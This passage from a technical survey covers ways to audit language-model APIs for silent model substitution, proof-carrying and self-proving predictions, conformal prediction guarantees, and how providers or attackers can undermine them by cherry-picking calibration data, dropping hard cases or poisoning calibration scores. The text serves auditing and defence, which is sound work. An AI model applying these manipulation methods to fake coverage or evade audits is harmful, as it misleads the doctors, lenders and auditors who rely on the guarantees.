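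The test was tried on 290 altered versions of five open models. An altered model produced a larger difference than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares texts. Running the test every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, while the algebra test would cost $332 and the text comparison $146.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The providers they contacted did not confirm any particular one. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It works only on services that return log probabilities, as 23% of the services they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace did. Because it compares a service only with its own past, it would never detect a provider that had served the wrong model from the start.

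### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A model equality test checks whether a service's outputs have the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. One version compares texts token by token. Suppose two answers from the same source, whether the copy or the service, match at 20 positions on average, but an answer from the copy and one from the service match at only 18. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4, and it would be zero if the distributions were the same. The auditor again uses shuffling to judge whether noise alone could produce a value this large.

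Cai and colleagues tested this and other methods against providers that try to hide a substitution. They focused on quantized copies, which store weights with fewer bits to save money. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's writing did no better than guessing. The model equality test sometimes detected the substitution when every answer came from the quantized copy, but when only 20% did, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Comparing log probabilities with those of a trusted copy gave the strongest signal, although log probabilities also varied with hardware and software.

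*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that makes better use of each query. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each, and has the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. The copy then scores every answer by how highly it ranks the answer's tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100, so its percentile ranks across the prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

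Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over all shares of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models. For 8-bit copies, it was 13% for one model and 5% for the other two, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 86%.

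An honest provider can also fail such a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a service with a single reference installation confuses legitimate deployment choices with substitution. It therefore requires a test to flag each honest provider in its evaluation no more than 10% of the time.

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can fix the random numbers used to choose tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then match those of a trusted copy, and that 300 tokens are enough to identify a 4-bit model almost perfectly. This check gives much stronger evidence about the text, but the auditor still needs the weights.

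### If the reported probabilities are false

These tests were mostly designed to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes temperature changes from its audit because they don't increase profits when customers pay by the token. For our lender, however, a temperature change is enough to turn an approval into a review.

A service could run the advertised model but divide its logits by 1.5 before reporting probabilities. The text tests would still pass because they don't check the reported probabilities. Log-probability tracking would also miss the change if the service had always made it, since the false values are as stable as the real ones. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could compute the probabilities and find that a reported 76.9% should be 85.8%, but nobody outside the lender has a copy of its private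 model.

If a private language model samples its answers, an auditor can compare the reported probability with how often the answer appears. At a true probability of 85.8%, 200 repeats of one prompt should give "repays" about 172 times, whereas a reported probability of 76.9% implies about 154. The difference is three standard deviations, so the auditor would usually notice. But the provider can pass the check by sampling answers at the higher temperature too. The check is also useless for a classifier that always returns the top label.

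| Evidence | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Is the score bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The cryptography and the equations representing the model | 72 to 94 times the model's GPU time with FlashProve | Yes, if the proof covers the temperature and softmax |
| Sampled trace | That different models have clearly different traces | 5.8 ms to commit and 3.4 MB per proof for Llama-2-7B; reveals some weights | Weakly, because one altered neuron escapes most audits |
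| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the keys | 3 to 15% lower throughput | Yes, if the attested program applies the temperature and signs the score |
| Statistical tests | That the service treats test queries like any others, and that any reference copy or reported log probabilities are genuine | From $0.14 a year for hourly tracking to 10,000 local answers for one rank-based test | No |

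A provider can combine these methods, for example by signing every score inside trusted hardware and producing full proofs only for disputed scores. A stolen hardware key would then not be enough to defend a false score, because the provider would also have to prove that the committed model produced it.

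## Predictions that carry a proof about the answer

A proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The correct answer is 53, but the model answers 51. The provider can still produce a valid proof that the committed model gave this answer.

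A proof-carrying prediction comes with evidence about the answer itself. It consists of an output, a certificate and a checker. The checker is a simple procedure that reads the input, the output and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. The user must trust the checker but not the model or the company that runs it. The idea resembles proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes proof-carrying code as a method in which an untrusted programmer supplies a proof that a program satisfies the user's safety policy.

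### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to prove their answers correct to a fixed checker, called the verifier. For greatest common divisors, the certificate is a pair of integers. Given 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and supplies 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, then confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159.

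This proves the answer because any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model answers 51, the verifier rejects it because 51 does not divide 212. If the model answers 1, which divides both, no certificate exists because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

In general, the verifier may ask the model several questions before it decides. Write $F^*(x)$ for the correct answer to input $x$. The verifier must be complete, so that some prover can always convince it of $F^*(x)$. It must also be sound, which means that for every input $x$, every answer $y$ and every prover,

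$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } (x, y)] \leq s \quad \text{whenever } y \neq F^*(x).$$

The soundness error $s$ is zero in the divisor example. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Soundness protects the user on every input and against any model, while β is an average over that distribution for one model.

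Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce many examples, each with an input, the right answer and a certificate that the verifier accepts. Someone has to generate these certificates, which is easy here because the extended Euclidean algorithm finds them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and certificates, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This method needs no example certificates, but the model must already produce some that the verifier accepts, so it works best after transcript learning.

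They tried both on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. In a third version, the examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. The last column follows from the other two:

| Training | Right answers | Proved answers | Right answers among the unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
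| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

When the verifier accepts and $s$ is zero, the answer is right whatever probability the model attaches to it, so the certificate replaces the confidence score. A rejection is much harder to interpret. With plain transcript learning, about 603 of 1,000 answers come with a valid proof, 385 are right but unproved, and 12 are wrong. An unproved answer is right 97% of the time, so the user has little reason to discard it. A missing proof is a real warning only with the model that proves nearly everything it gets right.

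A dishonest provider cannot get a wrong answer accepted, but it can withhold certificates. To keep a particular user uncertain, it can claim that the model found no proof, and the user cannot tell whether this is true without finding a proof independently.

If $s$ is above zero, the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right, so $1-s$ is not a confidence score. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a model can prove 90% of its right ones. About 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 70% of the time, but 52% are wrong if it is right only 1% of the time. Users should therefore require a very small $s$, which they can usually get by repeating the check with fresh random questions.

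Each skill needs its own verifier and, with the methods tested so far, its own trained model. For many predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, nobody knows how to write a verifier.

### Short certificates from training data

In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) use training examples as certificates. Suppose a lender's policy is to approve everyone whose points total reaches a secret cut-off, and a model predicts that an applicant with 5 points qualifies. If the lender previously approved somebody with 3 points, the cut-off is at most 3, so the prediction must be right. That past case is the certificate, and checking it requires no knowledge of the model.

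More generally, let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of rules, here all possible cut-offs, and let $b$ be a number of errors to allow for in the data. A set of training examples is a $b$-robust certificate for giving case $x$ the label $y$ if

1. at least one rule in $\mathcal{H}$ makes at most $b$ mistakes on the set, and
2. every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes at most $b$ mistakes on the set gives $x$ the label $y$.

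The label is then correct under two assumptions: the true rule belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, and at most $b$ of the training examples are wrong.

With $b = 0$, one approved applicant with 5 points or fewer is enough to certify approval. With $b = 1$, that approval might be a clerk's error. Two such approvals, say at 3 and 4 points, are enough, because any cut-off above 5 would be wrong about both. But the data may not contain two. Suppose the lender has only three records: approvals at 3 and 6 points and a refusal at 7.

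| Cut-off | Records it gets wrong | Mistakes | Decision at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 7 | 1 | Approve |
| Above 3, up to 5 | 3, 7 | 2 | Approve |
| Above 5, up to 6 | 3, 7 | 2 | Refuse |
| Above 6, up to 7 | 3, 6, 7 | 3 | Refuse |
| Above 7 | 3, 6 | 2 | Refuse |

Only cut-offs of 3 or lower make at most one mistake, so the three records together certify approval. The refusal at 7 contradicts both approvals, so if only one record is wrong, it must be the refusal, and the approval at 3 is genuine. All three records are necessary. Without the refusal, for example, a cut-off of 5.5 would reject the applicant while making only one mistake.

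Under the two assumptions, the lender cannot produce a false certificate by choosing which records to show, because the true rule makes at most $b$ mistakes on all the data and therefore at most $b$ on any part of it. However, the lender can hide evidence against the assumptions. If it approved somebody with 3 points but refused somebody with 4, the data contain at least one error, and showing only the approval hides this. An auditor should therefore have the lender commit to the whole dataset and check it for contradictions.

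The size of a certificate depends on the class of rules. If a straight line separates approvals from refusals on a chart of income and age, three approved applicants whose points form a triangle around a new applicant's point are enough to prove that the new applicant is approved. Any line with all three points on one side has the whole triangle on that side. But if exactly one of 1,000 payments is fraudulent, proving which one it is takes 999 examples, one for each legitimate payment.

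Borderline cases are the hardest to certify. Suppose the true cut-off is 3 and applicants' points are spread evenly from 0 to 10. With $b = 0$, an applicant with 5 points has a certificate once the data include someone between 3 and 5, and 14 random records give a 95% chance of that. An applicant with 3.1 points needs 299 records for the same chance. Blum and colleagues prove that the data required grow roughly in inverse proportion to the "certificate coefficient", the smallest share of cases a rule can get wrong if it is wrong about the applicant. The coefficient is 20% for the applicant with 5 points and 1% for the applicant with 3.1.

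Confidence based on a short certificate still depends on the two assumptions. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) attaches a number to each prediction, the share of the training data that an adversary could corrupt without making the label wrong. If the lender approved four people with 5 points or fewer, approval at 5 points is right even if any three records are false. The number is not a probability, and the user still has to judge whether more than three records might be false. But this guarantee is stronger than one that only rules out corrupted data having changed the prediction, because a model that refuses everyone, whatever its training data, would meet that weaker guarantee and often be wrong.

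If no certificate exists, the data do not determine the label under these assumptions. For example, if the lender refused somebody with 4 points and approved somebody with 6, cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 both fit the data but give different decisions for an applicant with 5. The lender can prove that no certificate exists by presenting two such cut-offs, and an auditor with the data can confirm that both fit. A self-proving model provides no comparable way to tell whether it failed to produce a proof or the proof was withheld.

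Modern neural networks are so flexible that two of them can fit all the training data and still disagree about almost any new case, so this method would nearly always have to abstain. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by assuming that the true rule is fairly simple. Suppose the lender refused people with 1 and 2 points and approved people with 3 and 6, and any rule is possible. A rule that approves at 5 points can switch just once, from refusing to approving, but one that refuses at 5 must switch at least three times. Approval is therefore right if the records contain no errors and the true rule switches fewer than three times. The user must decide whether a rule with three switches is plausible.

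### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output for cases where a user only needs to know that an output follows a written rule. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always check with a yes or no result. For a signed input $x$, the AI system returns an output $y$ with a proof that $\varphi(x, y) = 1$, and independent validators check the proof by computer. Before acting on $y$, the user records a commitment to the output, the proof, the rule and the validator's version in an append-only log, and reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, rules for self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

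The method covers only rules that can be stated in a restricted logic, such as conditions on a finite list of items or on measurements over a limited time. It does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule itself.

Our lender could use this to prove that it followed its policy of sending every applicant who scores below 80% to review. The applicant's score of 77% is an input to that rule, so the proof would be just as valid if the lender had invented the score. Even a proof that also covered the score's computation would not show that 77% is a good estimate of the chance of repayment.

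The rule may also contain mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a proof checker removes the need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, but cannot catch an error in the specification. If somebody writes "above 80%" where the policy should read "below 80%", the lender can prove that it followed the rule even though it sent its most reliable predictions to review instead of its least reliable ones.

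A missing proof may mean that the output breaks the rule or only that the system failed to find a proof. In *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025), Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded in writing code with machine-checked proofs 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI has become much better at formal proofs since then, so failures for lack of skill should be rarer. With proof-carrying output, the user can also check the rule directly, because a computer can always determine whether the output follows it. This is easy for a tax return but could take too long for a complicated rule.

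### Testing the idea on a medical diagnosis

Suppose a model reads a patient's file, including a chest X-ray, and reports pneumonia with a confidence score of 90%. A self-proving model would need a verifier for whether the patient has pneumonia. But two patients can have identical files when only one is ill. If a verifier given only the file accepts "pneumonia" for the sick patient, it must also accept it for the healthy one. A further laboratory test might distinguish them, but then the diagnosis would come from the test.

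*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. Better AI provers have since made this less true of mathematics and software. They do not help with the diagnosis, because the file lacks the necessary information.

A doctor could instead question the model about its reasoning. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how a person can limit the risk of accepting a false claim by checking details one at a time. The method requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. If a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement exposes the problem with probability at least 1/50. Nobody knows the equivalent probability for asking a model why it predicts pneumonia,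 and a model can give plausible answers that support a wrong diagnosis.

Short certificates look more promising. Blum and colleagues mention a doctor who wants to know why a model recommends a treatment. Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia when a blood marker exceeds a cut-off, and even the best cut-off misdiagnoses 500 of 10,000 past patients. A certificate could consist of 501 past patients who had pneumonia with a marker no higher than this patient's. Any cut-off that clears this patient misdiagnoses all 501, so it cannot be the best. This proves that the best cut-off gives the diagnosis "pneumonia", but that cut-off is wrong for 5% of past patients. The doctor still needs a confidence score, which should probably be below 95% if the patient's marker is close to the cut-off.

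Proof-carrying output could establish that the diagnosis meets published criteria, given the findings in the file. But a patient can meet all the criteria without having the disease. *Beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes this as a gap between the world and the specification, which a proof cannot close. Proof-carrying output could also establish that a recommended dose is below the published maximum for the patient's weight, which would be useful even if the diagnosis is wrong.

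The doctor learns nothing if the hospital's model supplies no certificate that the patient has pneumonia, because the patient's file could not prove even a correct diagnosis. The hospital can still ask for guarantees that hold on average over many patients, such as the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction.

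## Conformal prediction: what the guarantee says and what must be fixed in advance

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, because it depends only on how a new case ranks among past ones. Vovk, Gammerman and others developed the method in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that the version used most often in practice is split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once.

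### Nine past patients

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. To turn these probabilities into prediction sets with an error rate $\alpha$ of 20%, the company does the following:

1. It trains the model on one group of patients and chooses a conformal score $s(x, y)$, a number that is large when diagnosis $y$ looks wrong for patient $x$. Here the score is one minus the model's probability for $y$.
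2. It takes $n$ other patients with known diagnoses, the calibration cases, and computes the score of each patient's true diagnosis.
3. It sorts these scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k = (1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of at most $q$.

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.90. Then $k$ = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.62. The model gives a new patient probabilities of 50% for pneumonia, 41% for heart failure and 9% for bronchitis. The corresponding scores are 0.50, 0.59 and 0.91. Only the first two are below 0.62, so the prediction set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

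At an error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the largest score, 0.90. At 5%, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would include every diagnosis.

### Why the set contains the true answer

The proof imagines that we already know the new patient's true diagnosis, so that we can rank its score among all ten.

1. The true diagnosis is in the set exactly when its score is at most the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores.
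2. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new score ranks eighth or lower among all ten. A score that ranks ninth or tenth has at least eight calibration scores below it.
3. The ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that we could reorder them without changing their joint distribution. The same fixed score function applies to all of them, so their scores are exchangeable too.
4. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, and the chance that it ranks eighth or lower is 8/10.

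Ties can only raise the coverage. Without them, coverage is at most $1/(n+1)$ above the target.

Only step 3 relies on exchangeability. The new patient must come from the same population as the calibration cases, which the next section examines, and the company must have chosen the score function without using those cases. If the company had trained the model on them, their scores would tend to be lower than the new patient's, and the threshold would be too low.

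### What the guarantee does not promise

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for this reason, since a hospital uses only one of those sets. If patients are independent and no scores tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage once the calibration set is fixed. It is a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$, if these are whole numbers. With our nine patients, there is a 20% chance that the sets cover less than 70% of future patients. With 999 patients, the standard deviation of coverage is 1.3 percentage points. A company could then use the 821st smallest score instead of the 800th and have a 95% chance that its coverage is at least 80%.

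The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 90% of patients are under 75 and the sets cover 85% of them, but only 35% of the older patients. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, which meets the 80% guarantee.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 80% for each patient given everything in that patient's file. This is called conditional coverage, while the average over patients is called marginal coverage. No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every population when the files contain continuous measurements, because no exact file is then expected to recur. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by taking any file $x$ and any diagnosis $y$, however absurd, and altering the population slightly so that a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of patients have exactly file $x$, always with diagnosis $y$. In the altered population, the method must include $y$ for file $x$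 at least 80% of the time. But a sample of $n$ patients has at most an $n\varepsilon$ chance of containing any of the added patients, so samples from the two populations are nearly indistinguishable. The method must therefore include $y$ almost as often in the original population, and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that it must do so at least 80% of the time there too.

The method must therefore include each possible diagnosis at least 80% of the time for every file. This makes it no more useful than a method that ignores the file and returns the full list with probability 80% and an empty set otherwise.

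The company can achieve coverage within a few large groups by dividing patients into those groups beforehand and computing a separate threshold for each. It can also group by diagnosis, which matters for rare diseases. If 5% of patients have a certain disease, sets that always omit it can still reach 90% coverage overall. To prevent this, the company compares a new patient's score for that disease only with the scores of past patients who had it. In the general form, called Mondrian conformal prediction, groups can depend on the file, the diagnosis or both. Each group needs enough calibration cases. At a 10% error rate, a disease with only eight cases goes into every set.

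### Choosing after seeing the data

The company benefits from small prediction sets, because they are more useful to doctors and make the model look precise. If the company sees the calibration data before making its choices, it can shrink the sets by reducing coverage while still advertising the original guarantee.

A company that chooses its error rate after seeing the calibration data voids the conformal guarantee. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who computes 95% sets, finds that most of them contain every class, and switches to 80%. To see the effect on coverage, suppose that conformal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the company has nine calibration cases. If the two largest scores are within 0.05 of each other, 90% sets need a threshold only slightly higher than 80% sets do, so the company promises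 90%. Otherwise it promises 80%. On average, its "90%" sets then cover 89% of new cases and its "80%" sets cover 76%, so both fall short of what it promised.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla solve this problem with a threshold rule strict enough for the guarantees at all error rates to hold at once. To claim 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration cases, a simple version sets the threshold above 94.3% of the scores. With 95% probability, the coverage claims for all error rates are then true, so the company can choose whichever rate it likes.

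E-values allow a similar choice. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the assumptions hold, so a large one is evidence against them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, divide the new case's score by the average of all $n+1$ scores:

$$E = \frac{(n+1) \times \text{new score}}{\text{sum of the calibration scores} + \text{new score}}$$

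Under exchangeability this e-value averages exactly 1, so the chance that it reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The prediction set contains every answer whose e-value is below $1/\alpha$. In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025), the user first fixes the size of the set, say two diagnoses, and then finds the error rate that produces it. For our patient, with the negative logarithm of the probability as the score, a set of two diagnoses has an error rate of 31%. The rank method would have given the same two diagnoses at 10% if the company had fixed that rate in advance, so in this example the freedom to choose later weakens the guarantee.

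Under the e-value guarantee, the actual error rate divided by the promised one is at most 1 on average, but the average error rate can still exceed the average promised rate. Suppose the company promises 10% errors for half its patients and 40% for the rest, and the actual rates are 5% and 60%. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so the guarantee holds. But the sets miss 32.5% of diagnoses, more than the 25% promised on average. Gauthier and colleagues note that when the promised rate varies little, the average error rate matches the average promised rate, but only approximately.

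Choosing the model or the score function afterwards causes a similar problem. If the company tries 100 models on the calibration cases and keeps the one with the smallest sets, that model probably fits those cases partly by luck, which does not carry over to new patients. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2026) discusses an earlier bound on the resulting loss of coverage. With 1,000 independent calibration cases and a 90% target, choosing among 100 models lowers coverage by at most 6.1 points. The company can avoid the loss by choosing the model on one part of the data and computing the threshold on another, but this leaves fewer cases for each step. The paper's own method avoids splitting the data by including the new patient in the selection step, so that the patient influences the choice of model in the same way as the calibration cases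 do.

The loss can be much larger if the company picks the smallest set separately for each patient. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with methods that choose their sets at random. Suppose each of ten methods returns the full list 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, independently of the others. Each has 90% coverage, but the smallest of the ten sets is empty unless all ten are full, so its coverage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One of the paper's remedies is to choose at random among the five smallest sets. Any set then has at most a one in five chance of being selected, twice its chance if all ten were equally likely, so the error rate at most doubles. Ten sets with 5% error each would still give at least 90% coverage.

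The company could also manipulate the data split. Suppose it has a large pool of past patients, draws 20 separate calibration samples of 99, and keeps the one with the lowest threshold. Its "90%" prediction sets then typically have about 84% coverage. Testing the sets on new patients would reveal the shortfall but not its cause, since an honest company that draws a single sample has a 3% chance of doing as badly.

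### Dropping the hardest cases

Suppose the company has 1,000 calibration cases and removes the 100 with the highest scores, calling them data errors, but follows every other step correctly. With 900 cases left and a 90% target, $k$ is 0.9 × 901, rounded up to 811. The 811th smallest remaining score is also the 811th smallest of the original 1,000, but the company should have used the 901st. The true coverage is therefore 811/1,001, or about 81%.

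Wang (2026) analyses such filters in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*. After filtering, the guarantee holds only for new cases that would pass the same filter. In our example, 90% of patients would pass. The sets cover 90% of those patients and none of the others, so overall coverage is again 81%. Wang shows that the loss of coverage on clean data depends on the covariance between passing the filter and having a low score. If the company had dropped 100 patients at random, the covariance would have been zero and coverage would have remained at 90%.

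An auditor shouldn't treat every exclusion as manipulation, because real datasets contain errors. Suppose 10% of records are corrupted, and a filter keeps 95% of the good records but only 20% of the corrupted ones. The corrupted share falls to 2.3%, which may well improve coverage. Wang favours filters that look only at the patient's file, because filters that also use the diagnosis are more likely to remove correct but difficult cases. The company should also finalise the filter using separate data.

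### What to commit, and what a proof could cover

For outsiders to rely on the guarantee, the company should commit to these choices before it sees the calibration cases:

- the model, its temperature and the conformal score
- the error rate, or a method that allows a later choice
- where the calibration cases come from, how many there will be, how they are drawn and which ones may be excluded
- any groups that get their own thresholds.

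The company should then commit to the calibration cases and their diagnoses, so that it cannot swap them later. If it saw the calibration cases before committing to its model, it could choose a model to suit them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification process for private models that uses this order, with the provider seeing the audit data before committing to its model.

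Even with a timestamped commitment, the company could have studied its old records beforehand. Using patients who arrive after the commitment, or letting the auditor draw the cases, is safer.

Zero-knowledge proofs could then show that the company followed the procedure without revealing the model or the patients' files. Four statements are needed:

| Statement | What the proof would establish for the nine patients |
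|---|---|
| Scores | Each score is one minus the committed model's probability for the committed diagnosis |
| Ranking | At least eight scores are 0.62 or lower, and at least two are 0.62 or higher |
| Threshold | The error rate and the number of cases give $k = 8$, so $q = 0.62$ |
| Set membership | Pneumonia and heart failure score at most 0.62, and every omitted diagnosis scores more |

The ranking statement doesn't require sorting or even exact scores. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce checking when labels are expensive. The paper studies ranked lists of candidate answers, where the score is the position of the first acceptable one. Once enough scores are known to lie on each side of the threshold, nobody has to check the remaining candidates. The method needed 15% to 82% fewer checks than going through the lists one at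 a time and gave identical prediction sets.

No published system appears to prove all four statements. The closest is the calibration audit by Rabanser and colleagues, which proves a committed model's predictions on a committed reference set and then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. It would cover most of the scores step, but it computes averages instead of a rank. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) provides other components, including proofs for softmax, for selecting the largest values in a list and for Merkle trees. The company would have to prove the model's output on every calibration case, but only once for each threshold. Even a complete system could not prove that the diagnoses are correct or that future patients resemble past ones.

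### Testing coverage with outcomes

An auditor can also test the finished sets on new patients whose diagnoses become known. This works no matter how the company chose its threshold, as long as the auditor selects the patients and the company cannot change the sets afterwards. For example, if the sets cover 870 of 1,000 patients, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 85%.

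Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish the promised 90% coverage from the 81% that results from dropping hard cases. With 100 patients, the auditor could raise an alarm if the sets cover 84 or fewer. This rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm if true coverage is 90%, and a 19% chance of missing the company if true coverage is 81%. With 1,000 patients and an alarm at 860 or fewer, both kinds of error have a probability below 1 in 10,000.

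Diagnoses often arrive one at a time, and an auditor who repeats the 100-patient test after each one will eventually raise a false alarm against almost anyone. A sequential test avoids this. The auditor starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 whenever a set contains the true diagnosis, and by 0.19/0.10 = 1.9 whenever it does not. If true coverage is 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the number does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, by Ville's inequality, which Gauthier and colleagues use for their own sequential sets. So the auditor can check after every patient and stop at any time.

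Ten misses among the first 40 patients would bring the number to 26 and trigger the alarm. At a true coverage of 81%, the alarm goes off after an average of between 82 and 100 patients. The number usually shrinks if coverage is above about 86%, so the alarm rarely goes off for an honest company whose calibration sample was slightly unlucky.

An overall test would miss the low coverage of the older patients in the earlier example, which was 35%. If the auditor knows which groups to check, it can test each one separately. If not, it can use a method proposed in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a second model to predict from the file whether the set will contain the true answer, then averages the distance between predicted coverage and the target. In the earlier example, accurate predictions would give an average distance of 9 percentage points,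 even though overall coverage is exactly on target. Half of that would come from patients with too little coverage and half from those with too much. The second model needs many labelled cases and can be wrong.

The auditor should also check for coverage that is too high, because some providers benefit from large sets. Suppose our lender sends every applicant whose set contains both "repays" and "defaults" to review. If it drops the easiest 500 of 1,000 calibration cases, its nominal 90% sets cover 95% of outcomes, and more applicants go to review. This still satisfies the promise of at least 90%, but the correct procedure with 1,000 cases and no tied scores averages at most 90.1%. Coverage of 95% on a large sample is therefore good evidence that the lender didn't follow the procedure.

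Even a two-sided test cannot detect a useless score function. Suppose the company hashes each patient's file into a number between 0 and 1 and uses that number as the score for every diagnosis. About 90% of patients then get a set containing every diagnosis, and the rest get an empty set. The company can commit to this function in advance and prove every step, and the sets will have the promised 90% coverage, even within groups. The auditor has to look at the size of the sets to notice the problem.

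## How coverage fails under poisoned data, altered inputs and changed context

A company can follow the conformal procedure honestly and still sell prediction sets that omit the correct diagnosis far too often. The coverage guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Someone outside the company can violate that requirement by corrupting the calibration data, altering a patient's X-ray, or changing the other information given to the model with the patient's file.

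### Poisoned calibration data

In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the threshold was the eighth smallest, 0.62, and a new patient's set contained pneumonia (0.50) and heart failure (0.59). If an attacker replaces the two highest-scoring cases with easy ones that score close to zero, the threshold falls to 0.35 and the patient gets an empty set. If the attacker instead mislabels the two easiest cases, raising their scores to 0.97 and 0.98, the threshold rises to 0.97 and bronchitis (0.91) joins the set. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes both attacks for systems in which several organisations each report their own calibration scores.

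The damage depends on whether the attacker can choose which cases to replace. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, study calibration data in which a random share $\varepsilon$ of the scores comes from a different distribution. Write $F_1(q)$ and $F_2(q)$ for the shares of clean and contaminated scores at or below the threshold $q$. Coverage of clean new cases is then at least

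$$(1-\alpha) - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F_2(q) - F_1(q)\bigr].$$

With a 90% target, about 90% of clean scores are below the threshold, so $F_2$ can exceed $F_1$ there by only about 0.1. If random contamination replaces 50 of 1,000 scores with very low ones, coverage falls only to 89.5%, whereas very high ones raise it to 94.7% and enlarge the prediction sets. An attacker who replaces the 50 highest scores with very low ones reduces coverage further, to 85.0%.

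Ordinary labelling mistakes usually raise nonconformity scores, because a good model gives a wrong label a low probability. On a dataset of photographs with real labelling mistakes, Clarkson and colleagues found considerable over-coverage, and they made the prediction sets smaller by correcting for the mistakes.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the influence of each poisoned case by taking a vote:

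1. A hash of each calibration case assigns it to one of several parts. The assignment depends only on the case itself, so adding one case does not move the others.
2. Each part produces its own threshold, and therefore its own prediction set for a new case.
3. The final set keeps an answer only if enough of these sets contain it.

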